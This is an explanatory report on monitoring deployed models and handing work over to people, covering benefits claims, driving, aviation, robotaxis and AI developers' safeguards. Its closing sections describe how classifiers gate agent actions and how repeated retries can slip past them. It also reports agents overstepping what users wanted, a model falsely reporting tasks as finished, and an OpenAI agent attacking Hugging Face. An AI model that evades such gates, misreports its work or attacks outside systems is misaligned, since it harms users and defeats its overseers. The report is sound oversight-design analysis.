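**Anytime-valid** tests control false alarms no matter how often anyone checks the results. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one such approach, called testing by betting.

The agency starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the statement that the model's error rate is at most 2%. One suitable bet doubles the money for each wrong decision in the audit and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 for each right one. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

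0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the agency cannot expect to make money. The amount it holds is an **e-value**, a measure of evidence against the statement. If the statement is true, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if staff check it every day for ten years.

If a model has an error rate of 4% from its first day, the money reaches $20 after about 400 checks, so the method is useful for a new or newly repaired model. It is much less useful for one that has worked well for a long time, because after a good year almost none of the dollar would be left. If the error rate then doubled, the money would take about ten months to reach $20.

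CUSUM uses the same evidence as the bet, since each change in its score is the logarithm of the bet's multiplier. Resetting the score to zero fixes the problem of accumulated losses, but it means the agency has to accept an occasional false alarm. A sensible combination would be to run CUSUM all the time and add the bet for the first few weeks after each update.

### Drift that does no harm

Inputs often change without doing much harm, as on one of Lee's tasks, so a monitor that reacts to every change would disrupt a system that is working well. Large samples make this worse because even small changes become statistically significant. If the share of self-employed claimants rose from 10% to 11.5%, one day's claims would be enough for a significant result. Yet even if the model were wrong on 10% of self-employed claims and 2% of others, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.12 percentage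 points.

Other methods therefore test for harm directly. The method in the 2021 paper on tracking risk checks whether accuracy, or another loss chosen beforehand, has worsened. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average loss since monitoring began with its loss under normal conditions.

The agency should normally respond to an alarm on the inputs by doing more checks, not by switching models. A broken data feed is an exception. If 40% of claims suddenly arrived without an income figure, the agency should switch models without waiting for the audit's error count.

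Harm without input drift is a more serious problem. When legislators raise the income limit for a benefit, the claims look the same as before but some of the right answers change, and no input monitor can detect that. The agency knows in advance when the new rule takes effect, so it can use that date as a trigger and have caseworkers review the affected claims until the model passes a new test.

### Changes hidden in the average

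An overall error rate can also barely change while errors rise sharply in a small group. The benefits model decides 140 claims a day from self-employed people. If its error rate on them rose from 2% to 10%, the overall rate would rise only to 2.6%. The agency's CUSUM would tend to fall at that rate, because it rises on average only when the rate is above 2.9%. Chance runs of errors would eventually set off the alarm, but only after more than five weeks on average.

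A separate chart for the self-employed works better. A random daily audit of 100 claims includes about eight of theirs. If the chart is designed to detect a rise from 2% to 10% and gives one false alarm a year, Wang and Xie's approximation puts the detection delay at about 12 days. Twenty such charts for groups of the same size would produce 20 false alarms a year. The agency could reduce the total to one by setting each chart to give one false alarm every 20 years, which would lengthen the delay only to about 17 days.

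Groups that make up 1% of claims are harder to monitor, because a random audit includes only one of their claims a day. Someone also has to think of the group beforehand. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a CUSUM for calibration that needs only a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It can respond to kinds of cases that nobody has listed, but according to the paper, it may take longer to signal if they appear only occasionally.

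Medical studies support the concern about small groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied a drift monitor to past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted deaths in hospital, and its score measured how well it ranked patients by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test, the score fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Averages over time can also hide changes. The monitor found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

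*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to look for growing differences in a clinical model's performance between groups of patients. It tried three thresholds in 48 runs, and none of them detected the change in every run. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but took longer to detect the change. The average delay understates this drawback of stricter thresholds because it excludes runs in which they missed the change entirely. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and advises organisations to set an acceptable false-alarm rate using data from their own patients.

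### A ladder of responses

Since no threshold is both quick and reliable, it makes sense to attach mild responses to weak evidence and drastic ones to strong evidence. Banking regulators have done this for statistical models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* covers models that estimate a daily loss which a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days:

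- With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and nothing changes.
- With five to nine, it is in the amber zone and the bank must hold more capital.
- With ten or more, it is in the red zone. The capital requirement rises further, or the supervisor bans the model.

A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to replace its model with the regulators' standardised method. A day without the necessary data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot reduce its count by failing to measure.

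The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why a single cut-off would be inadequate. With a limit of five exceptions, 10.8% of accurate models would fail, while 43.9% of models with twice the permitted rate of exceptions would pass. With a limit of ten, almost no accurate models would fail, but 97% of those inaccurate models would pass.

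The benefits agency could build a similar ladder on its CUSUM score. The false-alarm figures below are approximate and assume 100 checks a day.

| Step | Trigger | False alarms | Action | Return criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More checks | Score of 2.5, or an alarm on inputs or outputs | Every 18 days from the score alone | Audit 400 claims a day | Score back to zero |
| Tighter limits | Score of 4 | Every 100 days | Send the 50 least certain of the model's claims to caseworkers each day | Score back to zero, then below 2.5 for 1,000 checks |
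| Older model or fixed rules | Score of 5.25 | Once a year | Switch to the backup, with interim payments for claims it cannot decide | At most 46 errors in 2,000 checked claims |
| Full human processing | Backup fails its own audit, or income records are corrupt | Depends on the backup | Caseworkers decide urgent claims; everyone else gets interim payments | Model or backup passes the 2,000-claim test |
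| Withdrawal | Third confirmed deterioration in a year, or no repair within 60 days | Rare | End use of the model | New approval, as for a new system |

If the error rate doubled, the score would pass 2.5 in about two days. With the extra checks, it would then reach 5.25 within about another day, so the agency would change models after roughly three days instead of six. When nothing is wrong, the extra checks would add about a day of auditing every two or three weeks, far less than auditing 400 claims every day.

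The agency should switch to the older model if the errors began after an update, and to fixed rules if the claims have changed. If the older model has an error rate of 3%, switching to it needlessly would cause 18 extra wrong decisions a day. Each false alarm would then cause about 90 over a five-day return test, which seems acceptable if false alarms happen once a year.

The return test is stricter than the trigger so that the agency does not keep switching models. The same is true of the controllers that switch a rover to its backup. During the test, the repaired model proposes decisions in the background while auditors check them. If it makes at most 46 errors in 2,000 claims, the agency can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3%. A model with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time.

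At this agency, full human processing is among the most harmful steps on the ladder because it creates a queue, even though it looks like the safest. It therefore needs a time limit, set by the budget for interim payments. A hospital with enough nurses to assess every patient without its model might reasonably put this step first.

Some errors should bypass the ladder. If the model wrongly ends payments that someone needs for medical care, one confirmed case is reason enough to stop it from ending payments until staff understand why the error happened. Such errors are too rare for staff to see a pattern on a chart in time.

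## Handing over to people

Most fallbacks at the benefits agency end with a caseworker, and the calculations so far have used a fixed capacity of 250 caseworker decisions a day. But people, like any other backup component, have a response time, an error rate and a capacity. All three can get worse in an emergency, when a system is most likely to need help.

### How long a driver needs

The clearest rules on response time are in United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These control a car's steering and speed at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can turn to other things on the car's screens but must be available to take over. When the system needs the driver, it issues a **transition demand**:

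1. The system gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and suspends any film or game on the car's screens.
2. It keeps driving while it waits.
3. Within 4 seconds, it strengthens the warning and adds one that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a controlled stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started.
5. The car stays where it stops, with its hazard lights on, until someone moves it by hand.

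After a severe failure, the stop can begin immediately.

At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The system therefore has to issue the takeover demand more than 520 metres before an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit. If something unexpected happens, such as a load falling off a truck, it issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem and has to handle the situation alone until the driver responds.

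The system also has to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movement. If a driver falls asleep, up to 30 seconds can pass before the system detects this. It may then warn the driver for 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand. It waits at least 10 more seconds before it begins to stop the car, which could have travelled nearly two kilometres by then.

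Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to do so at motorway speed when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 if the driver had been busy with another task. The slowest drivers would not have been ready when the car began to stop, but this is tolerable because the stop is a planned default.

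People who take over quickly can still respond poorly. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking less for other traffic. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a handover. The regulation partly allows for this. If a driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check can't establish whether the driver has understood what is happening around them, such as a motorcycle being about to overtake.

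Real drivers may well be slower than these figures suggest. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies and found that people responded faster if they had already done one takeover in the same experiment. A driver on the road may not have had a transition demand for months. People in a simulator also know someone is testing them.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot without warning, in an aircraft that could not stop. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. According to AIN's summary, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit, with two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals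 then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall.

The copilots took over an aircraft in level flight at 35,000 feet. If they had held its pitch and engine power steady, it would probably have kept flying safely until the readings recovered about a minute later. But the cockpit messages listed functions that had stopped working, such as the autopilot and automatic thrust, without stating that the airspeed was unreliable. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the instruments did not directly show the angle of attack, which would have revealed a stall.

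The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed, and a continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly kept pulling back, and the crew never identified the stall. Once the measured airspeed had fallen very low, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm.

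The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but could not work out in time what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean just under four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died. In the last recorded values, it was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute with its nose 16 degrees up.

BEA, quoted by AVweb, describes how failed attempts to understand the situation and a breakdown in teamwork made each other worse until the "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other crews had kept control in similar icing, so the task was possible. Relying on the crew was still a weak fallback, because it required two surprised people to make the right diagnosis in under a minute. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, BEA recommended better crew training,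 clearer instrument messages and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

### Skill and attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. Skills fade without practice, so someone who rarely controls the machine has to take over when it is hardest to control. Even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

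A study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors' skills might fade within months of starting to use AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible polyps in some examinations, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

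The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than detection without AI in the first. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so the patients or the workload may have changed, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on. The study is a good reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how large the loss is.

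The benefits agency could protect its caseworkers' skills by rotating them through the audit team, where they would decide ordinary claims from scratch. Otherwise they might see only doubtful claims, with the model's proposal already on the screen.

An AI system's suggestion can cause **automation bias**, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, as the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 45.5%. A wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

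This kind of bias is hard for a manager to see. If 98% of the model's proposed refusals are right, a caseworker who approves them all unread will also be right 98% of the time. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screeners, who hardly ever see a real weapon. They address it by adding fake images of weapons to the scans. The agency could add a few claims with known errors to each caseworker's queue and count how many the caseworker catches.

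A person can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

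Seven companies had assured a US senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The report also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, since Waymo requires only a local licence from its staff abroad. The agent's location makes the lack of a US licence an unlikely explanation. A wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting. A safer design would require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car pass, though this would take more staff time.

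### An experiment with angry customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well handovers worked at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent that could handle standard enquiries by itself. A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. An algorithm also monitored the chats and triggered a handover if the problem was beyond the agent's ability or the customer seemed frustrated.

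The agent handled 11,069 chats. The table compares them with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| Handover | Share of chats | Length | Customers returning within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
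| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Human workers had to step in on 65% of the chats, which is a lot for an agent that handled only standard enquiries. When the agent had failed for technical reasons, they got the chat back on track, though it took some extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats, they replied more slowly, wrote less, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other handovers.

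Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in a chat, when workers may have felt it was beyond repair. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised the workers, not the timing of the handovers. The researchers matched each chat to a similar one on 12 characteristics, but frustration develops during a chat, so the customers in the matched chats may still have been easier to please. Pay may have mattered too. Workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats but apparently not on the kind the agent handled. This may have made it easier to give up on an angry customer, but it cannot explain why workers tried harder with technical problems, for which the pay was the same.

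Workers who supervised the agent also got slightly higher ratings (0.09 points) on the ordinary chats they handled themselves, probably because they had more attention to spare. A company could instead employ specialists who only supervise. They might notice frustration sooner, but they would lose touch with ordinary work, as Bainbridge warned, and spend their days with annoyed customers.

### The San Francisco blackout

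Even skilled and attentive people are little help if too many requests reach them at once. In the blackout of 20 December 2025, too many requests reached Waymo's remote staff and its hotline for the emergency services. The table combines Waymo's account, from a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), with the city's account, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The city's account also represents the views of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

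| Time (p.m.) | City's account | Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | | First dark traffic signals detected |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation fire and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | |
| 3:00 | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline around this time | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 | | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
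| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way | |
| 5:28 | Staff call the hotline about the ambulance | |
| 5:32 | The city sends crews to another fire and tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area | |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 | |
| 5:55 | Staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance | Waymo suspends its ride service |
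| 6:00–8:00 | Most reports of trouble with robotaxis come in | |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the second fire, the dispatcher was still waiting 21 minutes after the city had told companies to avoid the area. California's updated rules give a company two minutes to direct its cars away.

SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars. Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals.

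Waymo argues that counting these stops overstates its effect on traffic, because some had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFMTA replies that the city's records understate the effect, because staff were too busy with the emergency to write everything down. The agency still found 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of the blocked vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The 96% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

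The hotline should have been a way around the backlog. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had slowed both its answers to the cars and the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, in which the cars' normal source of help and the emergency route for moving them failed together. An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text Waymo.

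Waymo declined to give the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, but two weeks earlier it had published figures that allow a rough estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is about one agent for every 43 cars. That could be plenty if the cars rarely send requests for help, but all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars do.

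If each request took one minute to answer, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour. The 829 cars in the blackout could have reached that limit by sending about five requests an hour each, and a car in a district without working signals might reach a dark junction every minute or two. A staff that can easily handle the average load can therefore fail when one event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

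In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith speculates that a company's poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause delays to spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival could then waste time on a blocked car, when answering the request from the car in front would have freed both.

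The operator decided to suspend rides 55 minutes after the surge in requests and almost six hours after the first traffic signals went dark. The streets took time to clear because cars without passengers still had to pass through junctions without working signals to reach a parking place or depot. The trigger for withdrawing a fleet therefore has to be set early enough that staff still have time to help the cars leave.

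Waymo tells its cars about regional outages and has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should warn its staff earlier. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rules needed to address. The city disagrees and wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University also sees a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

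Later events support the city's case. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An alert for dark traffic signals would not have helped with the floods, and the next emergency may be of another kind.

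Waymo acted earlier the next time, suspending its whole San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of incoming storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A forecast is a better trigger than a growing queue because it comes before the cars need help, but people lose their rides even when a storm turns out to be mild.

### A surge at the benefits agency

The benefits agency's caseworkers can review 250 claims a day and normally receive 200. Suppose a new application form confuses the model, and escalations triple to 600 a day. The backlog grows by 350 a day and reaches 1,750 after five working days. The agency then fixes the problem, and escalations fall back to 200. But the caseworkers have room for only 50 extra claims a day, so they need 35 working days, or seven weeks, to clear a backlog that built up in one. In general,

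days to clear = days of surge × (surge − capacity) / (capacity − normal load).

The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity, so a small increase in spare capacity shortens it a great deal. If the agency could review 300 claims a day, it would clear the same surge in 15 days instead of 35. Ending the surge after two days would also help, leaving a backlog of 700 claims that would take 14 days to clear.

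Having the caseworkers speed up could clear the queue but lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour, but getting through 600 claims a day leaves only 12.5 minutes for each. If this doubled the caseworkers' error rate on hard claims from 6% to 12%, they would make 72 wrong decisions a day, twice as many as the model normally makes on its 1,800 claims. The queue would disappear from the agency's statistics, but the harm from these errors would show up later in appeals.

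Letting the model decide more claims is no better if those claims really are doubtful. If it had a 90% chance of being right on each of the extra 350 claims a day, it would get about 35 wrong. The cost threshold for escalating a claim is also set as if a caseworker were free to review it, so it leads to bad decisions when the queue is long.

Interim payments are a better answer, and the agency can work out when to start them. If caseworkers take claims in order, a backlog of 2,500 means a wait of ten working days, which is the agency's limit. The surge would add 350 claims a day to the backlog, so it would pass 2,500 on the eighth day. The rule of ordering a payment for anyone who has waited more than seven days still works, but more people will need one, so the agency has to have the money ready before the first week is over.

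### What a usable handover contains

A handover must give a person enough information, time and authority to do something useful. For a benefits claim, the handover note could read: "The income on the form is $400 a month higher than in the tax record. The May payslip is missing. Rent is due on Friday. If nobody decides by noon on Wednesday, an interim payment goes out." The caseworker can see what to check first and knows that the claimant will not go without money if the check takes too long.

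The table sets out the parts of a handover, what can go wrong without each one, and what the agency could do.

| Part | What happened without it | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handover | Air France pilots saw a list of lost functions but no message that the airspeed was unreliable | State which facts conflict or are missing |
| Time available | Dispatchers had to ring back to ask when help would reach a blocked ambulance | Show the date by which the household needs money |
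| Default if nobody answers | Cars stood at dark junctions waiting for remote staff | Send an interim payment |
| Authority | Dispatchers on hold could not move the car themselves | Let caseworkers grant a claim or order a payment without further approval |
| Spare capacity | One surge overwhelmed both the remote staff and the hotline | Plan extra staff, and keep a separate phone line for urgent cases |
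| Practice | The copilots had never trained for this failure at high altitude | Give caseworkers ordinary claims to decide without the model |

Whether the handover should include the model's proposed answer depends on how much time the person has. A pilot with less than a minute needs an instruction first, such as to hold pitch and power, and can look for the cause afterwards. A caseworker has half an hour, and seeing "refuse" at the top of the file may discourage them from looking for reasons to grant. The agency should show the conflicting facts at once but hold back the proposal until the caseworker has recorded a decision. If the decision differs from the proposal, a second caseworker can settle it.

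The agency should also rehearse the handover. It could send caseworkers 600 test claims on a quiet day, some with planted errors, and measure how long they take, how many errors they catch and whether anyone orders the interim payments in time. Losing a day to the rehearsal would add 200 claims to the queue, which would take four days to clear.

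## Fallbacks and escalation at AI developers

If the benefits agency uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running its own, the developer's fallbacks can take effect during the agency's work. The developer can block a request, answer it with a different model, stop an agent partway through a task or withdraw the model from everyone.

### Blocked and rerouted requests

Developers run classifiers alongside their main models to detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's classifiers, the best documented, stop a conversation when they detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users continue a stopped conversation with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was less able to help build such weapons. As in the Simplex architecture, the backup is safer because it can do less.

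OpenAI has rerouted requests both to improve answers and to make them less useful to possible attackers. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it expected to respond more carefully. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like possible cyberattacks to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected to reroute very little coding traffic but gave no rate.

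Anthropic has published refusal rates for its weapons classifiers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that an early version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% of traffic in a later version. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is lower. Newer models may have different rates.

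Even at a rate this low, most of the people affected are innocent, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its classifier flags 50,000, including 900 of the dangerous ones. The other 49,100, or 98%, are harmless. Blocking a request is a harsh response to such weak evidence. Answering with an older model instead would inconvenience most of these users only slightly, but it reduces the risk only if the older model is less dangerous.

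At a rate of 0.05%, the benefits agency would have about one of its 2,000 daily claims blocked or rerouted to a different model. A caseworker can easily take one more claim. But if the agency doesn't notice the rerouting, it could be relying on a model that makes different mistakes and escalates at a different level of confidence. The agency should record which model answered each claim and send any rerouted claim to a caseworker.

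### Approval and stop rules for agents

Agents can edit files, run programs and send messages, so developers attach triggers to their actions as well as their text. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had to ask the user before making a purchase, required the user to watch while it sent email, and refused to make bank transfers. The reliability of such rules depends on how they are enforced. In OpenAI's tests of Operator, an earlier agent, the model asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have.

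Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In March 2026 it described an alternative called auto mode, which works like this:

1. Actions on a list of safe ones, such as reading a file, go ahead, and so do edits inside the project folder.
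2. A fast classifier checks every other action and errs on the side of suspicion.
3. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the slower check objects too, auto mode blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

The fast classifier alone would have blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of ordinary use, but the slower check cut that to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would get 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 checked actions. If mistaken blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. So when three blocks do occur in a row, either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person can help with both.

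Auto mode is weaker at catching real overreach. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few examples the true figure could be about 9% to 30%. Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time and within ten 84% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic because near-identical attempts would probably get the same verdict, but they show why the limit on consecutive blocks should be low.

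Agents also need a limit on repeated failures. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how organisations operate such agents, Jarmak (2026) warns that unlimited retries add load when a system has the least spare capacity, much as Waymo's cars did at dark junctions. An agency could make its agent stop after, say, three failed attempts at the same step, or once the agent has used a fixed amount of time or money.

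Jarmak also distinguishes a gate from advice. A review is a gate only if a rejection stops the action, so an organisation should test whether it does. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. A thousand good file edits are not evidence that an agent can safely delete a database. In one incident Jarmak discusses, an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it, which exposed both to a common-cause failure.

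### What an agent's handover should contain

When an agent stops, the person taking over needs to know what has already happened outside the conversation. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to order 2,600 interim payments, and the connection to the bank fails partway through. A useful handover could read: "The bank has confirmed 1,840 payments. The order for claim 1,841 was sent, but the bank has not confirmed it. The other 759 orders have not been started. Three attempts to reconnect failed. No more orders will go out until someone approves them."

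Claim 1,841 is the difficult one because repeating the order may pay the household twice, while skipping it may leave the household unpaid. Jarmak proposes giving each outside action a permanent identity before the agent attempts it, so that a repeated order with the same identity returns the first result instead of creating a second payment. If the bank's system can't do this, the note has to include an instruction for the caseworker to check with the bank first.

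For an action awaiting approval, the note should include the exact action, the rule that blocked it, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens if the answer is no. For example, it should read "Delete 312 claim files from 2019, with no backup" rather than "Permission needed to clean up old files", which is not enough for a decision.

The note should also use evidence from outside the agent. Jarmak cites a test with 1,750 runs in which one model submitted its work as finished every time, although an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. In the payments example, the figure of 1,840 should come from the bank's records, not the agent's own summary.

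### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a whole model based on what it can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems without human help.

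These thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, depends partly on how much computing power went into a model. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could meet the threshold in one but not the other.

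A capability threshold can trigger a response early if the developer acts on suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capability, and it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools without waiting for proof. But a capability threshold does not measure whether a model is behaving badly or whether its containment works, and OpenAI has relied mostly on incidents to find that out.

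### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first interruption that summer, when the company paused access to a model built for long tasks because staff using it saw failures that its evaluations had not covered. Later, in July, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The table shows what OpenAI stopped after each problem and what had to change before it resumed.

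| Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of failure in a long-running model | Staff access to the model | New evaluations, monitoring and user controls |
| Hugging Face attack | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Review of each workload under stricter controls |
| The attack, plus early evidence about Astra | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger containment and wider monitoring |
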